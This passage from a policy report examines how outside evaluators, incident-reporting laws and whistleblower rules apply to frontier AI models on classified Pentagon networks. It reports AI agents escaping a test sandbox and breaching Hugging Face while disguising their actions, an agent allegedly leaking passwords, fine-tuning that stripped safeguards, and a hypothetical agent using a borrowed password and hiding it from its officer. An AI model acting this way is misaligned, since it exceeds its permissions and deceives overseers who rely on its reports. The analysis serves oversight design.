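| Logs | They record what went wrong in real use | Almost all are out of reach, because they describe operations |
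| Realistic tasks | A model may pass short tests and fail on long, messy files | The evaluator can invent tasks, but can't tell how closely they match the real ones |
| Freedom to publish | Without it the public learns nothing | The government reviews the text first |

A clearance could give an evaluator access to everything in the table except the last item. The evaluator's organisation would have to find a sponsor, as a lab does, and persuade the agency that its staff needed the information. The staff would normally have to be US citizens. A lab with its own clearance could sponsor an evaluator as a subcontractor, but the evaluator would then be working for the company it was judging.

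The logs are the hardest to replace, and the lab may not have them either. The Intercept reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked by Bloomberg News about an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, so an evaluator who depended on Anthropic for evidence couldn't have found out.

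### Testing the public model instead

An evaluator without a clearance can still test the commercial version of a model. The results are fairly good evidence of what the government version can do, because a modest amount of extra training rarely adds much general ability. They are weaker evidence of what it will refuse to do or whether it will mislead its users.

Fine-tuning can change these habits in ways the developer didn't intend. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. Both models are old, and neither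 team used anything like intelligence reports, so the figures are weak evidence of how a Pentagon version of a current model would behave. But the results show that a test done before fine-tuning can miss a problem that fine-tuning creates.

A government version may also differ on purpose, as Claude Gov does. If an evaluator found that the public Claude refused 98% of questions about nerve agents, nobody could infer Claude Gov's refusal rate from that result.

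A lab could narrow this gap without disclosing classified information. It could train a model on unclassified text, such as declassified intelligence reports, with the recipe it used for the government version, and give that model to an outside evaluator. If the model started to invent sources or help with weapons, the lab would have good reason to check the government version. A clean result would be less informative, because problems in the government version might come from the classified data, the system prompt or the surrounding software. No lab appears to have published such a test.

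### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

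Anthropic's arrangement is the more developed of the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, said the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

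None of the reported terms mentions classified work, but they exclude customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. A soldier's conversation with Claude is presumably customer data, so METR probably could not read the logs of a classified deployment even if secrecy law allowed it. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report, and could say there whether it saw anything about government versions of the models.

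OpenAI announced a narrower pilot on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four organisations taking part:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
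- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its pilot lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

None of these projects is about a government deployment. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) limit the programme to models in training and in use inside the company, which excludes the Pentagon's networks without naming them. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot fell short of what Altman had promised.

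Other researchers also criticized the assessors' limited access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

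The approved list could matter especially for classified work. OpenAI's cleared engineers are the staff most likely to know how a model behaves on a Pentagon network. They couldn't share classified details with Apollo, but they could tell it, for instance, whether the company has a procedure for retesting government versions. If they aren't on the list, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having even that conversation.

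### The accord and the state audits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the broadest promise of outside checks. Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed it on 29 September. Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A committee of the company's board will receive the results.

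None of the accord's four commitments mentions classified work. The controls that the auditor checks are supposed to cover models "during training and deployment". Running a model on a Secret network is deployment in the ordinary sense, so a company could fairly read the commitment as covering it. A company that read it otherwise would face no consequences. The accord is voluntary and one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method.

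Illinois will go further in 2028, when SB 315 begins to require annual audits of large developers. Whatever the law covers, the state can't give an auditor a security clearance or make the Pentagon open its logs. It is unclear whether auditors will see unclassified material about government versions of a model, such as the lab's reasons for deciding that a version needed no new safety report. An auditor could read that material without a clearance, but a lab might object that its federal contract forbids it to share even unclassified details.

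California's registry of auditors matters even less for classified work. It can help a lab or an official find a competent auditor, but being listed doesn't entitle anyone to see classified federal information. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI told Governor Gavin Newsom in October that it supported mandatory annual independent audits. If California adopted them, its auditors would face the same barrier as those in Illinois.

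### The government's own checkers

Several federal bodies can lawfully see classified work that METR can't. All are independent of the labs, but some are not independent of the Pentagon.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads the Pentagon office that checks whether major weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 so that the people buying a system wouldn't be the only ones evaluating it. By law the director may see all the department records and data that the job requires, including classified and proprietary information. The office sends Congress an annual report, and if the report is classified, it must also produce an unclassified version. In recent years it has put some findings in a separate edition that the public can't read because it contains controlled unclassified information.

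In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Toh and Ayoub (2026) say in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its testing of major weapons systems, and they doubt whether it can get enough data from AI suppliers to do its own checks, because many of the systems are proprietary. The office also concentrates on major programmes, so it might never review a chatbot that the Pentagon acquires under a prototype agreement unless the director chose to add it to the list.

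The Pentagon's inspector general has wide access to the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry that touches on intelligence, operational plans or certain other sensitive matters, but Congress must receive an explanation within 30 days. The inspector general usually publishes reports, with deletions where necessary. A 2022 report on Project Maven is a useful precedent, though it examined how officials managed the contracts rather than how accurate the software was. The office is also less secure than its legal powers suggest, since Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

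The GAO, which tested the four public chatbots, is the best candidate for an examiner independent of both the labs and the agencies, because it works for Congress. It has a legal right to agency records, some of its staff hold high clearances, and it often releases public versions of its classified reports. But it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, so an agency could stall an inquiry into a model that intelligence analysts use.

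The GAO may also be able to examine the labs' records. Other transaction agreements for prototypes that provide for more than $5 million in payments must normally include a clause allowing this. The labs' 2025 agreements had much higher ceilings, so they should contain the clause. The law exempts companies that have had no other recent agreement giving the government audit rights, and a senior contracting official can waive the clause. The public doesn't know whether the exemption or a waiver applies to a frontier lab.

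Congressional committees have the most power but publish the least about classified programmes. Members need no clearance, although their staff do, and the law requires the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees can demand testimony and attach conditions to the Pentagon's budget. But what the committees learn about secret programmes usually stays in closed hearings and classified annexes. Toh and Ayoub report that even basic facts are often hidden from Congress, such as which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work. The Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

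CAISI, which is outside the Pentagon and can test models in classified settings, could supply some of the technical skill that auditors lack. In August OpenAI also offered to give oversight bodies tools and expertise, through an initiative described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*. But a body that learned to test models mainly from OpenAI might miss the same problems OpenAI does.

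The GAO, the inspector general and the testing office don't seem to have published any report on how a frontier lab's model performs on a classified network. They may have begun work that is still secret, and the eight-company agreements are only seven months old.

### Can a cleared evaluator be independent?

If the government cleared a team from METR, the team would depend on the government for its access. Officials could choose evaluators they expected to be discreet and later withdraw a clearance from one who wasn't, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. He also ordered clearances suspended for people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. An evaluator with many cleared staff would have to consider the risk of similar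 treatment before it published an unwelcome finding.

Cleared auditors in other fields do publish unwelcome findings. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, set up by Congress in 1988, oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. It keeps cleared inspectors at some of the sites and regularly publishes reports on safety problems there. The Pentagon's financial auditors, who include private firms with cleared staff, reported every year from 2018 to 2025 that they couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether the department's figures were reliable. The audits continued even though each result embarrassed the department.

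These precedents show that an auditor can hold a clearance and still speak publicly, but both are backed by statute. When a 2018 Energy Department order narrowed the nuclear board's access, Congress responded by strengthening the board's rights in law. Financial auditors can also cite agreed accounting standards, whereas an agency could dismiss an unfavorable report on a chatbot as opinion.

The embedded evaluators have no such law to rely on. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits the parallel is imperfect. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's right to complain publicly about excessive redactions would also be hard to keep in classified work, because the Pentagon might insist on reviewing the complaint.

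## Detecting and reporting safety incidents on classified networks

Even an evaluator with permanent access to a lab can examine only what the lab knows. When a model fails in daily use, what the lab knows about the failure depends on whose computers the model runs on and who can read the logs.

### What the developer can see

A lab that serves a model from its own cloud can record each prompt and answer, the account they belong to and any tools the model used. Classifiers flag suspicious conversations, staff can compare one account with thousands of others, and the lab can cut off a customer within minutes. Privacy terms limit this monitoring, and some business customers negotiate contracts that stop the lab from keeping any conversations.

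In a government cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs separate data centres for public agencies, and the lab's model runs inside them. The cloud company or the agency usually holds the logs. The lab may get little beyond usage totals and the faults the customer chooses to report, unless its contract entitles it to more.

SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret material, and JWICS, its top-secret counterpart, have no connection to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). The lab sends in a copy of the model, and nothing comes back automatically because anything that leaves needs a security review. The lab learns of a failure only if the customer mentions it or the lab has cleared staff working on the network.

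OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment as cloud-only, but a cloud that holds Secret data is itself an isolated network, so the company's ordinary monitoring staff can't watch it from their usual workstations. In February OpenAI nevertheless wrote that the design would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating its own classifiers. This is plausible because, unlike a lab that only hands over a copy of its model, OpenAI could run a classifier inside the network to flag or block requests and have cleared staff read the flags.

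But a classifier reads text, and the red lines depend largely on facts outside the text. Suppose an analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks which phones visited a building twice. The classifier can't establish whether the phones belong to Americans, where the file came from or whether the analyst has a lawful reason to ask. If another user has the model rank targets, the ranking looks the same whether an officer checks each target or software passes the list straight to a weapon. OpenAI can probably catch crude violations with a classifier, but to confirm that there have been none, it would need information that only the customer has.

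The checks are also less independent than OpenAI's wording suggests. The Pentagon grants clearances to OpenAI's staff and decides who needs to know what, so it could give them access to some projects and not others. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether its cleared staff can open every flagged conversation, or whether its classifiers cover all the traffic. It could probably answer both questions without describing any operations.

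Monitoring for forbidden uses can also miss model failures during permitted ones. The logistics officer who received an invented fuel figure had not broken any rules. To catch that error, a monitor would have to compare the model's answer with the record of its database queries.

Anthropic has claimed to know much less than OpenAI. In a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that once the Pentagon had deployed its technology, it could not see how it was used or technically control it, and had no "kill switch". This helped its case, because the government was arguing that Anthropic interfered in how the military could use its models. But lying to a court would have been a serious risk, and the claim is consistent with Amodei's admission that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the Iranian school strike. It fits less well with thezvi's belief that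 Anthropic's engineers could monitor classified queries, unless they could do so only on site and with the customer's permission.

Anthropic knew the general kinds of use. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) gave intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as examples in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The next day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that "to the best of our knowledge" the two exceptions it had asked for had not affected any government mission. The hedge was appropriate for a supplier that hears about missions mainly from others. Anthropic evidently heard about at least one, since the government's evidence in the D.C. Circuit included the company's objection to an operation under consideration.

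### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a lab that can't see into a network will have little to report from it. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

| Critical safety incident | Effect of the exclusion for lawful federal activity |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | None |
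| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Removes harm where the risk came from lawful federal activity |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | None |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Removes cases where the only added risk comes from lawful federal activity |

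The exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it doesn't affect the kinds of incident that are defined without that term. If an agent on a Secret network ignored a command to stop and injured a soldier, the lab would have a reportable incident even if the operation was lawful. But the act doesn't define loss of control. A model that misreads an image and recommends the wrong target has made a mistake while still under control, so the resulting strike probably wouldn't count, however many people died.

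The provision on deception covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so it doesn't cover a model that deceives an Army officer. This gap matters more for classified work than the exclusion does. If the lab has no monitoring on the network, the model has none of the lab's monitoring to subvert, so a lab that watches its military deployments closely could have more incidents to report than one that doesn't watch them at all. The exclusion is also less useful to a lab than it looks, because a model that hides its actions on a military network might do the same when working for commercial customers, and that risk falls outside federal activity.

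The lab has 15 days after discovering a safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to warn whichever authority is appropriate for that incident. For a danger on a military base, this could be a federal agency rather than the state.

A report to the state can be short. On the reporting form, the lab gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the lab's internal use of the model. The lab could often do this without naming a military command or operation, though it would still need the Pentagon's approval. Secrecy law, or a strict conflict with a federal contract, could excuse the lab from reporting.

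The public can't request these reports under California's records law. Instead, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise national security or that federal law forbids it to disclose, and the act doesn't require it to note omissions. If the first report shows no incidents at government customers, readers won't know whether none happened, nobody noticed them, a lab was legally excused from reporting them, or the state left them out.

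Even that count could shrink, because the office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's if the rule is at least about as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. A lab that chooses to follow the federal rule no longer has to report to California. If Congress set up a confidential channel for reporting to the Pentagon and the office designated it as equivalent, the state might never learn of incidents reported through it.

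From January, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Its definitions largely follow California's, so it probably won't cover many more classified incidents. In the EU, makers of the most capable general models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines by severity: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for a death. A model copying its own weights out of a data centre would be reportable under the code even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's provision on weights requires an injury. But a version of a model built only for the Pentagon would probably fall outside the EU duties too.

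### Reports inside the government

The Pentagon and its suppliers already report many kinds of failure to each other, mostly in private. The oldest duties concern leaked secrets. Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a cleared company must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. It must also investigate any suspected loss or compromise of classified information and promptly report a confirmed one to the agency that supervises its security. A final report must then give the full name and social security number of the person primarily responsible. If an AI agent caused the loss or compromise, the company would presumably name whoever set the agent up.

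Companies that work on classified defence contracts must also immediately report cyber incidents on their approved classified systems. The federal regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, defines these as actions through computer networks that compromise a system or the information on it, or that could harm either. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it could cover an AI agent that used someone else's password, though not a model that lied in an answer without accessing anything it shouldn't.

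Companies usually have 72 hours to report a cyber incident on their unclassified systems. eCFR's *§ 236.4 Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures* requires this reporting duty in every kind of agreement under which a company's systems hold protected defence information, including the other transaction agreements that the labs have signed. For Air Force contracts that come with a DD Form 254, DAFFARS's *Security Incident Reporting and Procedures* (2024), a standard clause, requires the supplier to also notify the contracting office when it discovers a possible compromise of classified information at its own site.

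These duties mostly concern the supplier's computers. The Pentagon sorts cyber incidents on its own networks into categories such as intrusion, malicious software and "non-compliance activity". The last category includes users skipping a security update, and could also include an AI agent exceeding its permissions.

The military grades mishaps by the injury and damage they cause. The most serious class covers deaths, permanent total disabilities, destroyed aircraft and the costliest damage. If a model's bad advice caused a truck crash, investigators could record the advice as a cause, but they would normally not hear about a model that behaved badly without hurting anyone or damaging anything.

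Intelligence oversight reports are a better fit because they cover conduct. Pentagon units must report "questionable intelligence activity", meaning activity that may break the law or the rules on intelligence work. If a model searched Americans' messages without authority, the unit would have to report it even if no analyst had asked for the search. The reports go to a senior oversight official, and serious ones also go to a board that advises the president. The public occasionally sees them much later. In December 2014, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the NSA released heavily redacted reports covering more than a decade.

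None of these channels appears to have a category for a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Such an event can still be reported as a cyber incident or a questionable search, but an official who wanted to count cases of deception by models would have to find them among thousands of reports about human carelessness and foreign hacking.

A case on an unclassified network shows how little may become public even when the rules seem to apply. On 29 October WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the agent ran for two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the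 Pentagon's unclassified network to a risky outside website. WIRED's sources indicated that Accenture didn't initially report this to the government.

Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but didn't say who had carried it out. The Pentagon told WIRED that it doesn't comment on the status of its networks. According to IBTimes UK, nobody has publicly established whether the 72-hour rule applied. The main account rests on unnamed sources, and the two organisations that could confirm or correct it have disclosed almost nothing. There is no sign that anyone reached a classified system. But the Pentagon often tests software on the unclassified network before moving it to a classified one, and Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could behave normally during testing and act maliciously after the move.

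### Bills that would name the problem

Several bills before Congress would create the missing category. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced one of them, S. 5601, in September. It would require large AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon about evasions of safeguards, "unprompted autonomous actions" and other worrying behaviour. According to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, suppliers would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report worrying conduct after discovering that it is material. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the defence secretary would then have seven days to pass the most serious warnings to the armed services committees.

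The bill covers suppliers that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. Which suppliers meet that threshold may depend on whether the Pentagon counts a contract's ceiling or the much smaller sum it has committed. A supplier can't report conduct it doesn't know about, so the bill would do little to get a model's conduct on an isolated network reported unless the Pentagon told the supplier what had happened.

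A bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced alone in June would help with this by requiring logs and continuous monitoring for some high-stakes systems, according to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress 15 days before putting such a system into operation, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The logs are probably the most useful part, because without them an investigator may have nothing to examine.

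The House's draft of the annual defence bill proposes a broader Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, calls it the first of its kind but says many details remain vague. In November Congress was still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and it was unclear whether it would include the programme. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports to the federal government, as Saxena noted, but it would be a general law on frontier models, not a military one.

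### An agent that borrows a password

Suppose an officer asks an AI agent on a Secret network to list the spare parts one brigade needs. The agent is allowed to read only that brigade's records. It finds an administrator's password in a shared file, uses it to log in to a second brigade's database, and finishes the list with the data there. Its summary to the officer doesn't mention the password. A technician notices the login the next day, and it causes no harm. The Pentagon runs the network and has a direct contract with the lab.

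| Who might hear of it | Must anyone tell them? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's network defenders | Almost certainly, because the agent got into a database without authority |
| The agency that supervises the lab's security | Only if a system or employee of the lab's was involved and classified information may have reached someone not entitled to it |
| The lab | Only if its contract provides for this |
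| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not, because nobody was injured and the agent misled an officer, not the lab |
| Mishap investigators | No, because nothing was damaged |
| Intelligence oversight officials | No, unless the agent was doing intelligence work and broke its rules |
| Congress | Not under any general rule |

The lab that built the agent is best placed to fix it, but may have no right to be told that the agent took a password and left this out of its summary. If the fault comes from the model's general training, the commercial version probably has it too, and companies would keep using that version without being warned.

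The Pentagon may tell more people about the event than it is required to. It can brief the lab's cleared staff and authorise them to share the log with CAISI or with another supplier whose agents run on the same network. If the lab learns of the event, it can try to reproduce the behaviour outside the network, as with the fuel estimate.

By default, the public learns nothing about the incident, because California receives no report to count, the Pentagon doesn't comment on its networks, and the event is too minor to interest most people who might leak it. This is probably the most common kind of incident. It does little harm, but it is a warning, since the next password might open something more important than a parts database.

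### The Hugging Face reports

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a similar failure on a much larger scale, and the public knows a great deal about it. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to test them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether models can exploit known software flaws. According to Scientific American, an agent found an unexpected way out of its supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers.

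Later investigations revised that account. By September, *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) had described hundreds of agents that worked together to escape and disguised their actions.

The correction matters for prevention. After reading only the first account, a developer might have guarded the answers better, but the later account also gives them reason to restrict how agents work together.

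The public learned these details partly because the victim was a separate company that was free to speak. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could then show its logs to METR and to Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and both could publish. If the agents had attacked a military database from a Secret network, the victim would have been bound by secrecy and the logs would have belonged to the government. Officials could also have blocked or delayed each report.

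OpenAI needed a week to trace the 11–13 July attack to its agents, even though it took place during the company's own test. A lab with less access to the logs would probably have more trouble detecting such an attack.

Labs can also publish smaller failures. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security tests that had mistakenly given them internet access (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). It isn't clear that SB 53 required either company to publish anything, since nobody appears to have been injured. Their reports show how much a lab can disclose about an incident when it controls the evidence and chooses to be open.

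### Two reports on one crash

The military has long had a way to investigate aircraft accidents candidly and still publish an account. After a serious crash, the Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety board conducts the first, solely to prevent another accident. The board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use their confidential statements to punish them. Those statements and the board's own analysis are privileged, so the Air Force can withhold them from courts and the public. The Supreme Court upheld withholding such statements under the Freedom of Information Act in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984).

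A separate accident board then writes a public report. It receives the factual evidence, such as flight data and maintenance records, but not the confidential testimony, so it has to question witnesses again. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing eight people. In a report released the following August, the accident board blamed a gearbox failure and the crew's decision to keep flying after repeated warnings.

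For an AI incident, the privileged report could include the full logs and candid interviews with the operators and the lab's engineers. Cleared staff at other suppliers could read it and check their own models. The releasable report could name the model and describe its behaviour, the safeguard that failed and the repair. For the agent with the borrowed password, the releasable report might be only a page long and could leave out the brigades and the parts.

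Confidentiality might also encourage suppliers to come forward. Matt Triner, who runs an IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. A promise not to use engineers' statements against them wouldn't remove that fear, because the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could make the engineers more honest.

This approach has serious limits, however. Separating out testimony that is privileged to encourage honesty does not declassify facts kept secret for national security. Officials could still withhold the whole second report if the operation itself was secret. The military can also rarely deny a crash, because it leaves wreckage and grieving families, whereas an AI model's failure may leave only a log that few people are allowed to open. And the Air Force appoints both boards itself, so the public report is not independent.

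The rule for when to investigate would be the hardest part to adapt. Public accident reports normally follow deaths or very costly damage, and an AI reporting system with the same threshold would miss the borrowed password and most of the other failures that safety researchers want to study. The Pentagon would have to investigate based on what a model did, such as using access it had not been given or hiding an action from its operator. It would also have to decide how many of these events merit a full report, since a busy network might produce far more of them than the Air Force has crashes.

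## Whistleblowing when the evidence is classified

The person who notices a borrowed password may well be an engineer at the lab. If she has a security clearance, she has to consider two bodies of law before reporting it. The older secrecy laws specify which officials may hear a classified complaint. The newer laws protect AI workers who warn of dangerous models, but they have almost no rules for classified evidence. A report can be a crime under the secrecy laws even if it is a protected disclosure under the newer ones, meaning that they forbid retaliation for it.

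### Who may hear a classified complaint

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees a way to take a classified complaint to Congress. It also covers people who work for the agencies' contractors, so a lab's engineer could use it if she supported a model at the NSA. Her complaint must amount to an "urgent concern", which can be any of three things:

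- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy
- a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or the deliberate withholding of an important fact about one
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, against somebody who reported an urgent concern

The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still contact the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on how to do it securely.

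The definition leaves out much of what a lab's model may do for the Pentagon. If a model invents a source in an intelligence report, that is arguably a "deficiency" in an intelligence activity, but the term probably doesn't cover a fuel figure the model invents for a logistics officer, even if the consequences are worse.

The 1998 act gave whistleblowers little protection. An employee whose agency punished them for a complaint could do little more than report the punishment as a further urgent concern. In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbade intelligence agencies to punish their employees for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels, and it forbade any federal agency to take away an employee's clearance for the same reason. Congress later put most of this into statute, and in January 2018 it extended the protection to contractors' employees.

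Section 3234 of Title 50 protects whistleblowers' jobs and covers more than the "urgent concern" test does. An intelligence agency's contractor may not punish an employee for lawfully disclosing what she reasonably believes is a breach of federal law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But if she is fired for it, she generally can't sue and has to rely on an inspector general's investigation. If that fails, she can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that she get her job back, but the head of the agency only has to consider the recommendation.

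Employees of other Pentagon contractors have a much better remedy under section 4701 of Title 10. They complain to an inspector general, and the department can order the company to reinstate and compensate them. If the department refuses or does nothing for 210 days, they can seek a jury trial in federal court. But the section excludes disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, and anything a contractor's employee discovered while working for such an agency. This exclusion covers the NSA, which is an intelligence agency as well as part of the Pentagon. An engineer who reported a fault in a lab's model while working on the Army's logistics network could therefore seek a jury trial, but a colleague who reported the same fault while working at the NSA would get only a recommendation.

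It is also unclear whether section 4701 covers the frontier labs' agreements. The section refers to contractors, subcontractors and grantees, but doesn't appear to mention other transaction agreements, which are what the labs signed. A judge might well decide that an agreement worth up to $200 million is a contract in any ordinary sense, but an engineer would have to complain before finding out whether the section applied.

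### Losing a clearance

Many employees need a clearance to keep their jobs, and the government can revoke it. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, and it now covers contractors' employees too. An employee can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, and may receive up to $300,000 in compensation. The section gives employees no right to challenge the merits of the decision in court, and courts were already unwilling to hear such challenges. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

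This also weakens whistleblowers' job protections. If the Pentagon suspends an engineer's clearance, the lab can truthfully say it has no work she is allowed to do. Even if a court ordered the lab to take her back, it couldn't make the Pentagon restore her clearance.

A manager who resented her complaint could also start the process himself. Cleared companies have to report adverse information about cleared staff, and someone who has gathered evidence of a failure may have copied a log she shouldn't have. The manager's report might be accurate even if he made it out of spite. She could argue that it was a reprisal, but she would have to do so while the government investigated her.

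### Eight months to reach Congress

A recent case tested the route that the 1998 act created. On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint that included an allegation against Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) reports that the complaint reached congressional leaders only in February 2026. The employee alleged that somebody had limited the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed, also for political reasons, to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department.

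Both inspectors general who handled the complaint had doubts about it. Tamara Johnson, a career official who was then the acting inspector general, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but couldn't tell whether they were credible. Three days later, with new evidence, she concluded that the first allegation was not credible and that she still couldn't assess the second. Her office closed the matter that June. Her successor, Christopher Fox, wrote that he would probably not consider the same complaint an urgent concern if it came to him today. Fox had been an aide to Gabbard, and the Senate confirmed him on a party-line vote, so Johnson's doubts are more persuasive. The Republican who chairs the House intelligence committee also thought the complaint wasn't credible. The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, said after reading the complaint that he had "ongoing concerns"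 about its contents and the delay (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*).

None of these doubts removed the employee's right to go to Congress. The complaint stalled because the employee needed security instructions from Gabbard's office. Johnson's office, and later Fox's, asked for them at least once a month, Bertrand reported. In his letter to the committees, Fox gave several reasons for the delay:

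- The classification of the material was complex.
- Lawyers in Gabbard's office needed permission to read the complaint, and her general counsel couldn't see it until 1 December.
- The government shut down for 43 days from 1 October.
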